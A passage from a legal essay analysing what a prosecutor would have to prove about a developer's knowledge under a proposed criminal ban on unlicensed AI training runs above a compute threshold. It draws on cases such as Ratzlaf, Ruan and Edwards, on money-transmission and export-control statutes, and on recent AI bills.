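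The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) is closer to the problem of a numerical threshold. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from blackjack. He came back with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino had to report cash payments of more than $10,000, so he went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. Federal law prohibited splitting up transactions to keep banks from having to report them, and punished people who did so "willfully".

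Ratzlaf admitted that he had wanted to avoid the reports. The Court held, by five votes to four, that prosecutors also had to prove he knew that splitting the transactions was illegal. Justice Ginsburg pointed out that people can have innocent reasons for keeping transactions small, such as a fear that bank reports will attract burglars. Justice Blackmun answered in dissent that anyone who deliberately avoids a reporting rule already knows that the government regulates such transactions.

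A developer might likewise divide a planned run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations into two runs of 8 × 10^25 to avoid needing a license. If Congress prohibited "willfully" splitting runs for that purpose, *Ratzlaf* suggests that prosecutors would have to prove the developer knew that splitting was illegal. Congress could remove that requirement, as it did for cash transactions eight months after the decision. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, after that change prosecutors had to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the reporting rules.

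The table compares how these rules apply to a developer that knows the size of its run and that it has no license, assuming the jury believes the developer's account of what it knew about the law. Each column heading names the case that a court would follow.

| What the developer believed | *International Minerals* | *Liparota* | *Bryan* | *Cheek* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It had never heard of the Act and thought the run was legal. | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
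| It knew the run broke some federal AI rule but did not know about licenses. | Guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| It knew about the Act but thought it covered only companies that sell models. | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| It knew the Act required a license but thought the Act was unconstitutional. | Guilty | Guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |

In *Bryan*, Stevens distinguished *Cheek* and *Ratzlaf* because those cases involved highly technical statutes that could trap people who were doing nothing obviously wrong. A developer charged with willfully training without a license could say the same of a license requirement that depends on the number of operations used in training. Prosecutors would reply that *Bryan* was a licensing case too. This disagreement would matter only if the developer knew it was breaking the law but did not know about the license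 requirement, which is probably rare.

A state legislature should be careful with the word "willfully", because under section 2.02(8) of the *Model Penal Code* a person who acts knowingly normally also acts willfully. In a state that has adopted that section, changing "knowingly" to "willfully" might therefore give the founder no extra protection.

### The constitutional limit

These cases are about what Congress meant, so Congress can change the results by rewriting a statute. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lambert v. California* (1957) set a limit that legislatures cannot remove. A Los Angeles ordinance required anyone with a felony conviction to register with the police if they stayed in the city for more than five days. Lambert, who had a forgery conviction, had lived there for over seven years without registering. The trial court refused to hear evidence that she did not know about the requirement,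 fined her $250, and put her on probation for three years.

The Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Douglas, who later wrote *International Minerals*, held that due process required proof that Lambert knew of the duty to register, or at least that she probably knew. She had only remained in the city, and living there would not have led her to ask whether she had to register.

*Lambert* would probably not help the founder. Running thousands of chips for months is not passive, and Douglas contrasted the ordinance with licensing laws for businesses. Justice Frankfurter predicted in dissent that later courts would ignore the decision, leaving it "a derelict on the waters of the law". He thought that if courts took its reasoning seriously, they would have to strike down a great many other laws.

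A developer might have a better argument if the law changed during a run. Suppose an agency lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations, effective immediately, when a run had already reached 7 × 10^25. The team would have had no reason to ask about a license when it started. But because it was still training, a court might say it should have been following the agency's announcements. Congress could avoid the problem by giving developers time to apply after any change.

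### Whether large developers can be presumed to know the law

The main policy argument against the founder is that a company able to pay for such a run can also pay a lawyer. Frontier developers know that governments are interested in their work, and many lobby on AI bills. If ignorance were a defense, executives might avoid asking their lawyers questions or claim afterward that nobody had told them about the license requirement. The government warned in *Liparota* that self-serving testimony would make many cases impossible to prosecute. Proving what executives knew could be especially difficult because a company's conversations with its lawyers are normally confidential.

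But if large developers nearly always know the law, prosecutors should usually be able to prove that they knew it. In his dissent in *International Minerals*, Justice Stewart argued that jurors would easily infer that regular shippers knew the rules, whatever the shippers said. He thought the majority's decision would therefore mainly affect a person who shipped a regulated product once in a lifetime. Similarly, an AI law that did not require knowledge of the licensing duty could expose newcomers to prison for honest ignorance while doing little to make established laboratories easier to convict.

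Such newcomers are rare while runs above the threshold are expensive. If each chip costs $2 an hour, the earlier example of 20,000 chips running for 140 days would cost about $134 million. If that cost halved every two years, it would fall to about $4.2 million after ten years. A small company or a university group might be able to pay that without employing anyone who follows AI regulation. Congress kept small-time smugglers out of the cigarette law by raising the threshold, but a fixed compute threshold would cover smaller and smaller developers as prices fell.

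The law would also become better known over those ten years, which weakens the argument that falling costs justify a defense. By then, it would be hard to believe that a company had trained large models without hearing about licenses. Honest ignorance is more likely soon after the law takes effect or an agency lowers the threshold, and among organizations that do not think of themselves as AI developers. The model offense covers any training run of the required size, so it could apply to a drug company training a model on protein data. The company's lawyers might specialize in drug approval and never have read an AI statute.

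Congress could also require something between full knowledge of the duty and none. In 1960, the Senate voted to punish shippers who broke the rules on dangerous goods while "being aware" that the government had made safety regulations for such goods. Shippers would not have had to know what the regulations required. The House rejected that wording because it feared convictions would require little more than proof of a violation. Congress could similarly punish unlicensed developers who knew that federal law regulated large training runs, even if they did not know that it required a license. The founder who had never heard of any such law would not be guilty, but an executive who knew there were rules and did not read them would be.

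Another option is to require knowledge of the duty and ensure that developers receive notice of it. Ginsburg cited a case in which the government displayed notices telling travelers to report large amounts of cash, and the court treated the notices as evidence that a traveler knew the rule. The Treasury also considered making banks tell customers about the ban on splitting transactions, but withdrew the proposal in 1989. An AI law could require companies that rent out chips to send a notice about licenses to every customer that reserves enough chips to reach the threshold. A signed copy would make it hard for the customer's managers to claim ignorance, though a developer that owned its chips would have to get the notice another way.

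## Writing the license as an exception, and who must then prove what

In the model offense, the words "without a license required by this Act" are part of the definition of the crime. Congress could instead forbid all large training runs and make an exception for licensed ones:

> "Except as authorized by a license under this Act, it is unlawful for any person knowingly to conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations."

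Both versions forbid the same training runs, but making the license an exception can change who has to present evidence about the license at trial. A developer with no such evidence may never get to argue about what it knew. Federal drug law has the same structure, and the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Xiulu Ruan v. United States* (2022).

### Two doctors and their prescriptions

Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn were doctors licensed to prescribe controlled substances such as opioids. Section 841 of the drug law makes it a crime, "except as authorized", to knowingly or intentionally dispense these drugs, with penalties of up to life in prison. Under a federal regulation, a prescription is valid only if the doctor issues it for a "legitimate medical purpose" and in the "usual course" of professional practice. Prosecutors charged the doctors separately with writing prescriptions that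 failed this test. Both argued that their prescriptions were valid and that, if any were not, they had not knowingly broken the rule.

Ruan asked the trial judge to tell jurors that prosecutors had to prove he knew his prescriptions were outside his authority. The judge refused and instead told the jurors that a doctor acts lawfully when he prescribes in good faith and follows generally accepted medical standards. The jury convicted Ruan, who received more than 20 years in prison. At Kahn's trial, the judge defined good faith by what a reasonable physician should believe to be proper practice. Kahn received 25 years. Under instructions like these, a doctor who sincerely but unreasonably thought a prescription was proper could go to prison. Two appeals courts upheld the convictions.

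All nine justices voted to set those rulings aside. Justice Breyer, writing for six of them, held that "knowingly or intentionally" applies to the exception as well as the dispensing. He relied on the presumption from *X-Citement Video* and *Rehaif*. People want doctors to prescribe the drugs that patients need, so the lack of authorization separates a wrongful prescription from an innocent one. He also thought that the regulation's vagueness made lawful and unlawful prescriptions hard to tell apart, and that a weak knowledge requirement could deter doctors from treating patients properly.

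The government argued that "knowingly" could not apply to an exception that came before it in the sentence. Breyer replied that the precedent the government cited was about a jurisdictional clause and did not depend on word order. The same word-order argument would therefore probably fail against a developer charged under the exception version.

As a fallback, the government proposed that a doctor should be guilty if he had not made even an "objectively reasonable" attempt to stay within the bounds of medicine. Breyer rejected this because the statute contains no such words, and because guilt would depend on the mind of a hypothetical reasonable doctor instead of the defendant's own. The government warned that bad doctors would escape conviction by claiming to hold odd beliefs about what they were authorized to do. Breyer answered, as the Court had in *Cheek*, that the more unreasonable a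 claim is, the less likely jurors are to believe it.

The government's proposal would suit a legislature that wants AI companies to be careful about their licenses. Under that standard, a laboratory that never checked when its license expired could be guilty even if everyone there honestly thought the license was still valid. After *Ruan*, Congress would have to write such a standard into the statute, because courts are unlikely to read it into the word "knowingly".

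The Court did not acquit either doctor. It left the appeals courts to decide whether the jury instructions had met its standard and, if not, whether the error was harmless.

### The order of proof

Breyer also had to deal with section 885 of the drug law (*Burden of proof; liabilities* in the U.S. Code). Under that section, prosecutors do not have to "negative", or refute, any exception, either in the indictment or at trial. The person who claims the exception has "the burden of going forward with the evidence". The drug law has many exceptions, including ones for veterinarians, delivery companies and people with sick pets. Without section 885, prosecutors might have to rule out exceptions like these at every heroin trial.

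The majority read section 885 as moving only the burden of production. Once a defendant has produced some evidence of authorization, the burden of persuasion is on the government, which accepted that it must then prove the lack of authorization beyond reasonable doubt. If an AI law had the exception version and a provision like section 885, a trial would probably go as follows:

1. The government proves that the developer knowingly conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations. This probably includes proving that the developer knew the run was that large. The government does not have to mention licenses.
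2. The developer produces some evidence that a license covered the run, such as the license itself or a letter from the agency. It does not have to convince the jury.
3. The government proves beyond reasonable doubt that no license authorized the run and that the developer knew this.

If there is no evidence of a license at the second step, the government never has to take the third.

The second step need not be difficult. In *United States v. Black* (1975), the defendant argued that prosecutors had not shown that his prescriptions fell outside the medical exception. The trial judge thought Black had to produce evidence first, and found him guilty when he offered none. The Ninth Circuit held that the government's own proof that he was a practitioner was enough to raise the exception. In an AI case, a prosecution witness might similarly mention that the company held a license the year before,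 and the defense could rely on that testimony.

The outcome is less clear for a developer that admits it had no license but says it thought it did. The research team whose renewal the agency had refused can show why it believed it was authorized, but it cannot honestly say that it was. Breyer described the defendant's burden as producing evidence that the conduct was "authorized", so prosecutors could argue that evidence of a mistake is not enough. Under that reading, the knowledge requirement would have little effect, since it would protect only developers who still claimed to have been licensed. A court would probably accept the old license and the renewal application as sufficient evidence.

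### Alito's objection

The majority gave four reasons for treating the lack of authorization in section 841 much like an element: the word "knowingly", the role of authorization in making the conduct innocent, the severe penalties and the vague regulation. The first three would apply to an AI law with a ten-year maximum. The fourth might not, because an AI license would probably name the company, the dates and the data centers it covers. Prosecutors could rely on that difference, but they would probably lose the argument, because *Rehaif* did not depend on a vague regulation and the presumption is the same in both cases.

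Justice Alito agreed that the appeals courts were wrong but thought the majority was also wrong, because he saw authorization as an affirmative defense. Prosecutors must allege every element of a crime in the indictment and produce evidence of it, but section 885 relieves them of both duties for exceptions. Alito accused the majority of inventing a "new hybrid" of element and defense. He pointed out that self-defense also separates blameless people from guilty ones, but nobody uses the presumption about mental states to decide what it requires. He also asked whether the exception would stop being like an element if the agency rewrote its regulation more precisely.

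Alito also disagreed about the burden of persuasion. Defendants traditionally have to prove an affirmative defense by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely than not true, and he saw no sign that Congress wanted a different rule for drug crimes. Justice Thomas joined his whole opinion, but Justice Barrett did not join the part about burdens.

Alito is right that the majority's four reasons are hard to apply to other statutes. But his reading of section 885 is difficult to reconcile with the phrase "burden of going forward", which lawyers normally use to mean only the burden of production.

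Alito's approach would still have helped Ruan and Kahn. The medical exception came from the Harrison Narcotics Act of 1914, which the Court had interpreted to protect doctors who prescribed in good faith. Alito would have kept that protection, even for a doctor who made a reckless mistake. An exception for AI licenses would have no such history, so under his approach "authorized by a license" would probably mean that a license actually covered the run, and the research team's honest mistake would be no defense.

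Congress might also write the exception but leave out a provision like section 885. Prosecutors could then cite the old rule, which Alito quoted, that a person relying on an exception in a separate clause must prove it. The developer would answer that under *Ruan* the government must prove knowledge. Neither argument is clearly better, and Congress could avoid the dispute by adding one sentence to the statute specifying who must prove what.

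### A developer that never had a license

Ruan and Kahn could take the second step easily because they were licensed doctors. A company that never applied for an AI license has no certificate and no correspondence with the agency. Under section 885(b) of the drug law, courts presume that a person has no registration unless that person produces evidence of one. If an AI law had the same rule, prosecutors could convict such a company without calling a witness from the licensing agency.

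The exception version would therefore be worse than the model offense for the founder who had never heard of the Act. Under the model offense, the founder can argue that "knowingly" covers the words "required by this Act". A trial under the exception version would probably end before the founder's knowledge of licensing mattered, because Breyer made the government's burden depend on evidence of authorization, and the founder has none. The founder could object that someone who has never heard of licenses may be less blameworthy than a licensed doctor who ignores medical standards, but that objection is not evidence of authorization.

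An employee of a company that never applied for a license might have a better defense. Suppose a company lawyer emails an engineer that "the license came through", and the engineer starts the training run. The email is wrong, but it is some evidence of a license, so prosecutors would probably have to prove that the engineer knew the company had no license.

English law has a clearer rule for such mistakes. In the House of Lords case *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange Ltd* (1986), a subtenant was using a building in Soho, London, as a sex establishment that had never been licensed. A new licensing law let existing businesses continue while the council considered their applications, but the subtenant had not applied in time. Prosecutors charged the owner with "knowingly" permitting unlicensed use and its director with conniving at the offense. The director said he believed someone had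 applied.

The Lords held that prosecutors had to prove the owner knew that the use had no license, waiver or pending application and was therefore unlawful. Under Lord Bridge's approach, the court can infer this knowledge if prosecutors show that the defendant permitted the unlicensed use and there is no other evidence. If some evidence suggests an honest mistake about the license, prosecutors must disprove the mistake beyond reasonable doubt.

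Evidence of a mistaken belief is enough to reach Lord Bridge's second stage, whereas *Ruan* refers to evidence of authorization. The research team and the engineer would both easily reach the second stage. The founder probably would not, because the mistakes Lord Bridge listed were about whether a license, waiver or application existed, not whether the law required a license.

### Why courts used to make defendants show their licenses

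Long before section 885, courts put the burden on people who claimed to have licenses. In an 1886 Alaska case reported in the *Federal Reporter*, a man accused of selling liquor in Sitka had to produce a license if he wanted to rely on one. The usual reason is that a person with a license can easily show it, while prosecutors may struggle to prove that no license exists.

The U.S. Supreme Court approved this reasoning in *Rossi v. United States* (1933). The defendants had an alcohol still in a house. Prosecutors charged them with failing to register it and with running a distillery without giving the government a bond, but offered no direct evidence of either failure. The defendants did not testify. The Court upheld their convictions because the circumstances suggested that both charges were true, and the defendants could easily have disproved them with documents if they were false.

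*Rossi* supports prosecutors in AI licensing cases less than it first appears to. Federal law banned stills in houses, so the defendants could not legally have registered theirs or given a bond for it. Finding the still in a house was therefore strong evidence that it was unregistered. A large training run is not evidence of a missing license, since licensed companies would be expected to conduct such runs too.

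Prosecutors would also have little trouble proving that an AI developer had no license. According to *Commonwealth v. Jones* (1977), a Massachusetts gun case, the main decision against the old rule was *Brown v. United States* (1949), a case about carrying a pistol in Washington, D.C. The court in *Brown* noted that only one authority issued licenses in a fairly small area. A federal AI agency would cover a much larger area, but it would have few licensees and could search its own records in minutes. Prosecutors would find it harder to determine whether an ambiguous license covered a particular training run, but the agency that wrote the license could explain it at least as well as the developer could.

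Errington Edwards made a similar argument to the English Court of Appeal in *R v Edwards* (1974). Police had watched people enter his premises in Brixton, London, mostly after the pubs had closed, and later found a basement bar with about 70 people, most of them drinking beer. A jury convicted Edwards of selling alcohol without a license, although prosecutors had not tried to prove that he lacked one. His lawyer argued that the burden of proof should shift to the defendant only when the facts are peculiarly within his knowledge, and that the police could have checked a public register for a license.

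The court thought that argument would have considerable merit if the rule depended on who knew the facts, but it decided that the rule did not. Lord Justice Lawton, in a passage quoted in the Supreme Court of Fiji's *Lal v Reginam* (1977), pointed out that defendants know their own intentions best, so a rule based on special knowledge would make them prove they had no criminal intent. He based the rule on how Parliament had written the offense. If a law bans an act except by people with a license, the defendant must prove he had one, and producing some evidence is not enough.

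*Edwards* puts a heavier burden on defendants than *Ruan* does, but the liquor offense did not contain the word "knowingly", so an English court applying the exception version would have more reason to follow *Croyalgrange*. English judges also consider what is at stake for the defendant. In the High Court case *Fantasia Productions Ltd v London Borough of Redbridge* (2026), a traveling circus had to prove that it had permission to put up its posters. The judge thought this was fair partly because the offense had no mental element and carried only a fine. He also observed that when a license is at issue, prosecutors can ask the licensing authority. These points all favor a developer facing ten years in prison.

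### How far Congress can shift the burden

American courts can't always apply the rule in *Edwards*. If the absence of a license is an element of the crime, as it appears to be in the model offense, *In re Winship* prevents Congress from making the developer prove that it had one. Congress has more freedom if it leaves the absence of a license out of the definition of the crime, and two Supreme Court homicide cases show how much can depend on that choice.

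Stillman Wilbur killed a man in a hotel room and said that a sexual advance had provoked him. In Maine, an unlawful and intentional killing was murder unless the defendant proved that he had acted in the heat of passion after sudden provocation. In *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that this rule violated due process. Once the evidence raised the issue, prosecutors had to prove that Wilbur had not acted in the heat of passion.

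Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Patterson v. New York* (1977). Gordon Patterson had shot a man he found with his estranged wife. New York defined murder as intentionally causing a death, and let a defendant reduce the crime to manslaughter by proving that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. The Court upheld the law five to three because the defense did not contradict anything in the state's definition of murder. Justice Powell, who had written *Mullaney*, dissented. The two states asked defendants to prove much the same thing, so the result depended heavily on how each had defined the crime.

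The U.S. Supreme Court put the limit more simply in *Smith v. United States* (2013), saying that the government can't make a defendant prove a defense that negates an element of the crime. Calvin Smith had joined a drug conspiracy but spent its last six years in prison. He claimed that he had left the conspiracy too long ago to be charged, and argued that prosecutors had to disprove this. Justice Scalia disagreed because a person who leaves a conspiracy still joined it. He added that Smith was in the best position to know what he had done to leave, and that when Congress doesn't say who has the burden of proof, courts presume it wanted defendants to prove affirmative defenses.

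Congress could use this freedom to write a third version: "It is unlawful knowingly to conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations. It is an affirmative defense that a license under this Act covered the run." A court would probably uphold it. In a footnote, *Patterson* quotes an older opinion that used a general prohibition with exceptions as an example of when shifting the burden may be fair. Developers could object that Congress had made lawful businesses prove their innocence. Prosecutors would reply that Congress could ban all such runs, so it can require anyone who claims an exception to prove it.

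However, if Congress required proof that the developer knew it had no license, it could not also make the developer prove that it had one. A developer with a license cannot know that it lacks one, so proving the license would negate an element of the crime. *Smith* does not allow the government to make a defendant prove a defense that does this.

Who has the burden of persuasion matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose a company trains a model at its second data center. Its license covers "affiliated facilities", but the records that would show whether the data center qualifies are missing, and the jurors think there is a 40% chance that the license covered the run. If the government has the burden, they should acquit, since a 40% chance that the run was legal is a reasonable doubt. If the developer has the burden, they should convict, because the license probably did not cover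 the run.

An affirmative defense that requires a valid license also doesn't protect a developer that honestly but mistakenly believed it had one. Congress could extend the defense to a developer that proves its belief was reasonable. The research team might then be acquitted if it had followed up on its renewal application, but not if it had ignored several warnings from the agency.

The table compares the three designs on the assumption that the exception version includes a provision like section 885 and that courts would apply *Ruan* to it.

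| How the law treats the license | Who must first produce evidence about it | Who must persuade the jury, and of what | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of a license is an element | Government | Government: no license covered the run and, probably, the developer knew this | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| A license is an exception, as in *Ruan* | Developer | Government, if there is some evidence of a license: the run was unauthorized and the developer knew this | Beyond reasonable doubt |
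| A license is an affirmative defense | Developer | Developer: a license covered the run | More likely than not |

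## How existing and proposed statutes say what must be known

Congress can settle most of these arguments in advance by stating in the statute what a defendant must know. It did so in section 1960 of the federal criminal code, which covers unlicensed businesses that send money for their customers, from shops that wire migrants' wages home to cryptocurrency exchanges.

### Sending money without a license

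Section 1960 applies to anyone who "knowingly conducts" or owns an unlicensed money transmitting business, with a maximum sentence of five years. Unlicensed businesses include those that operate without a state license where state law makes that a crime, "whether or not the defendant knew that the operation was required to be licensed" (Justia, *Prohibition of unlicensed money transmitting businesses*, 2022). If an AI licensing law had a similar clause, the founder who had never heard of the law could not use ignorance as a defense.

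The original 1992 statute favored defendants more. It punished people who ran a business "knowing the business is an illegal money transmitting business", and the business had to be "intentionally operated" without a license. A defendant could argue that knowing a business is illegal requires knowing the law that makes it illegal. The gambler in *Ratzlaf* won in 1994 with a similar argument about splitting up his bank transactions.

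Congress rewrote section 1960 in October 2001 as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. After the September 11 attacks, investigators were looking for informal networks that moved money across borders, many of them without a license. A House committee report cited *Ratzlaf* as the kind of problem the new language was meant to avoid. The committee wanted to require proof that a defendant knowingly operated an unlicensed business, but not that the defendant knew a license was necessary. In 2006, the Fourth Circuit reversed a trial judge's dismissal of charges brought under the new text.

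The added words remove only the need to prove that the defendant knew the law. They do not address a person who knows the law but wrongly believes the business has a license, and the committee's description suggests that such a person should still have a defense. If an AI statute used the same words, the founder could not claim ignorance of the law as a defense, but the research team that thought its license had been renewed might still have one.

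Section 1960's "whether or not" clause covers only the state duty. The separate paragraph on businesses that fail to register with the federal government has no such clause, so a defendant could argue that Congress must have wanted prosecutors to prove knowledge of the federal duty. The committee report weakens this argument because it treats the two duties alike. Congress could have prevented the argument by putting the clause at the start, where it would apply to both.

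*One-hour Money Laundering*, a law journal article on the section, calls it "a stunningly powerful statute" and says prosecutors must prove less under it than for most violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main federal law against money laundering. The section's reach made it useful against cryptocurrency companies, some of which argued that nobody had told them whether the licensing rules covered their software.

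The Justice Department gave many unlicensed money transmitters back a defense that Congress had taken away, that they did not know they needed a license. In an April 7, 2025 memo titled "Ending Regulation By Prosecution", Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to charge unlicensed money transmission in digital asset cases only if they had evidence that the defendant knew about the license or registration rule and willfully violated it. According to Fenwick's *DOJ Memo Refocuses Digital Assets Enforcement Priorities, Dissolves Crypto-Enforcement Unit*, Blanche acknowledged that the law did not require this limit and that he was imposing it "as a matter of discretion". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses DOJ Limits on Crypto Prosecutions* (2025) reports that Caroline Pham, the acting chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, told her enforcement staff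 to apply the same limit to registration violations.

The memo covered the state licensing and federal registration parts of section 1960, according to NYU's *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets*. It left out a third part, added in 2001, which applies to anyone who transmits money knowing that it comes from crime or will be used to promote crime. This difference soon affected the case against Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. In May 2025, prosecutors in New York dropped the allegation that he had conspired to run an unregistered business, but kept the allegation under the third part. A jury convicted him on that allegation in August and could not agree on two other charges.

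Later the same month, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, narrowed the policy further. He said the department would not bring new charges under the third part against developers of truly decentralized software who have no control over users' money.

A future Justice Department could issue a similar memo about AI licenses. It would help the founder while it lasted, but defendants normally can't enforce internal charging policies in court, and a new deputy attorney general can withdraw them. Such a memo can narrow the cases prosecutors bring, but it can't broaden the crime. If Congress required knowledge of the licensing duty, no official could excuse prosecutors from proving it.

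### Exporting chips without a license

Unlike section 1960, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes sending a controlled item abroad without the required license a crime only if the person acts "willfully". The maximum sentence is 20 years. The controlled items include the most powerful chips for training AI models.

Most appeals courts apply *Bryan*, the case about the unlicensed gun dealer, to exporting without a license. To be guilty, the exporter must know that the export is illegal but need not know which rule it breaks. The leading decisions interpreted the same word, "willfully," in older laws on sanctions and weapons. In *United States v. Mousavi* (2010), about business dealings with Iran, the Ninth Circuit held that prosecutors did not have to prove the defendant knew of a specific licensing requirement.

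*United States v. Roth* (2011) involved conduct closer to that of a research laboratory. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project that used plasma to control the flight of drones. He gave Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to technical data from the project and took some of it on a trip to China. Roth argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data were on the government's official list of military items. The Sixth Circuit held that it was enough to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. This was easier to prove because a university official responsible for export rules had warned him. He received four years in prison.

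The Seventh Circuit required more knowledge in *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), partly because the two sides had agreed that "willfully" meant the defendant had to know a license was necessary. Doli Pulungan had tried to send 100 military-grade riflescopes to Indonesia. The court reversed his conviction for lack of evidence. His secretive behavior suggested that he thought something was illegal, but he may have been worried about an arms embargo on Indonesia that had already ended. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a belief that the export was illegal might have been enough to convict him.

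An AI developer could be in Pulungan's position if its executives hid the size of a training run because they wrongly thought federal law banned all runs above 10^26 operations, and they had never heard of licenses. A court following *Bryan* would probably convict them of willful unlicensed training, because they believed they were breaking the law. A court that required knowledge of the license requirement would not convict them.

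Prosecutors in chip cases have usually had better evidence than secrecy alone. In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with exporting advanced chips, including Nvidia's H100, without licenses. According to the prosecutors, the pair's company, ALX Solutions, started soon after the United States began to require licenses for such exports to China. It sent goods to shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia but received payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, including one of $1 million. Investigators also said they found messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips to China through Malaysia to avoid US export law.

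If those allegations are true, the messages alone would come close to proving willfulness, since people rarely plan to avoid a law they don't know about. The route and the payments are weaker evidence because they suggest that the sellers wanted to hide the destination, but a jury would have to infer why. An unlicensed training run doesn't require a false destination or a foreign shipping company, so prosecutors would often lack evidence of this kind.

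Export law can also apply directly to AI models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a license to export the unpublished parameters of certain models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Willfully violating the rule would have been a crime punishable by prison, but it did not require a license to train such a model in the United States. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

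Export law also has a written definition of knowledge that would be useful to someone drafting an AI statute. Where the export regulations use the term, it includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", and the government may infer this awareness from conscious disregard of known facts. This standard requires less than certainty but more than the awareness of risk that makes someone reckless. An AI licensing law with the same definition would make it easier to convict a manager who had seen strong evidence that a counter was missing some of the operations used in training.

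The other feature is a separate civil penalty. A company that exports without a license can owe a large fine even for an honest mistake, as the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). An AI licensing agency with the same powers could fine the laboratory with the faulty log, giving it a reason to count more carefully, and leave prison for people who knew what they were doing.

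### Nuclear licenses and the 2025 executive order

People who want to license frontier AI often compare it to nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibits building or operating a nuclear reactor without a license, with some exceptions for the government. A person who "willfully" violates that prohibition faces up to ten years in prison, the same maximum as in the model offense. The sentence can be life in prison if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

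A different section covers atomic weapons and makes it illegal to "knowingly" take part in developing, making or possessing one. The minimum sentence is 25 years. "Knowingly" is a weaker requirement than the one for unlicensed reactors, despite the heavier sentence, because no private person can obtain a license for an atomic bomb. Someone who knows they are building one can't have confused it with a lawful version of the activity. A reactor is legal with a license, so the operator's understanding of the law matters more when a jury decides guilt.

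A training run is more like a reactor than a bomb. If Congress followed the nuclear approach, it would use "willfully" for unlicensed training and might use "knowingly" for a system it had banned outright. But an engineer can recognize a bomb more easily than a dangerous AI model, especially before the model exists.

The Trump administration has also tried to limit criminal punishment for breaking regulations in general, through a May 2025 executive order titled "Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations". The order describes prosecution as most appropriate for people who "know or can be presumed to know" what a regulation requires and choose not to comply. It discourages strict liability and directs agencies that propose a regulation with criminal penalties to specify the mental state for the offense. Agencies also had to list their existing criminal regulations and consider adopting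 a default mental state for them.

The order would matter most if an AI statute left the compute threshold to an agency. A regulation that lowered the threshold could make a legal training run a crime, and the order would require the agency to identify what a developer must have known. But the order's phrase "can be presumed to know" lets prosecutors argue that any frontier laboratory knows the rules for its own industry, much as the Supreme Court presumed acid shippers did in *International Minerals*. The order also exempts the enforcement of laws related to national security, and an administration could easily put AI licensing in that category. A later president could revoke the order, and no executive order can change the mental state that Congress has written into a statute.

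### Reckless, knowing and willful in the AI bills

Members of Congress have not settled on one mental state for AI crimes. The December 2024 bill used "knowingly" for the crime of deploying a model after an official had prohibited it. Under that bill, the government tells the developer what the law requires before the developer can commit the crime, so the developer can hardly say it did not know about the prohibition. Tying the crime to an order avoids much of the dispute about the licensing duty.

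In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley used "willfully" in a bill to cut AI ties between the United States and China. The bill would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Hawley introduced it just as the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular with Americans, and critics warned that people could go to prison for downloading the chatbot. The word "willfully" would have protected a user who did not know the download was illegal, but not one who had read about the ban and ignored it.

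Hawley took a different approach in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a federal testing program for advanced AI systems. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarizes bills, the threshold is more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and the fines for violations are $1 million or more a day. Some chips can run parts of an AI model with integer (whole-number) operations, which an engineer might honestly leave out of the count if the threshold didn't include them.

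The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on civil penalties. A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to publish safety information or hire an outside verifier, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The amount rises to $10 million for violating an emergency order, and only a willful violation of such an order is a crime. Each order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. An executive who received an order and disobeyed it would struggle to claim ignorance, but an engineer who kept a model running because nobody had passed the order on would have a defense, which is sensible for someone with no say in how the company responds.

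Orders can also expire during an investigation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the government made a new finding of risk. If an executive restarted a model on day 91 without realizing that officials had renewed the order, prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew restarting it was illegal. This resembles the research team's mistaken belief that its license was still valid, but the executive's mistake is about a restriction.

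Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) is the strictest of these bills. Its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason. It would therefore convict people who would not have been guilty under the 2024 bill or Hawley's China bill. For example, the manager who ignored the engineers' warning about the operation counter could go to prison for up to 20 years.

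According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, and companies would afterward need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell them. That threshold, which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had already passed in 2024, is a tenth of the one in the model offense. The department could adjust the definition of advanced AI as the technology changed, according to Wilkins. A developer might therefore know its exact operation count and still be wrong about whether the law covered it.

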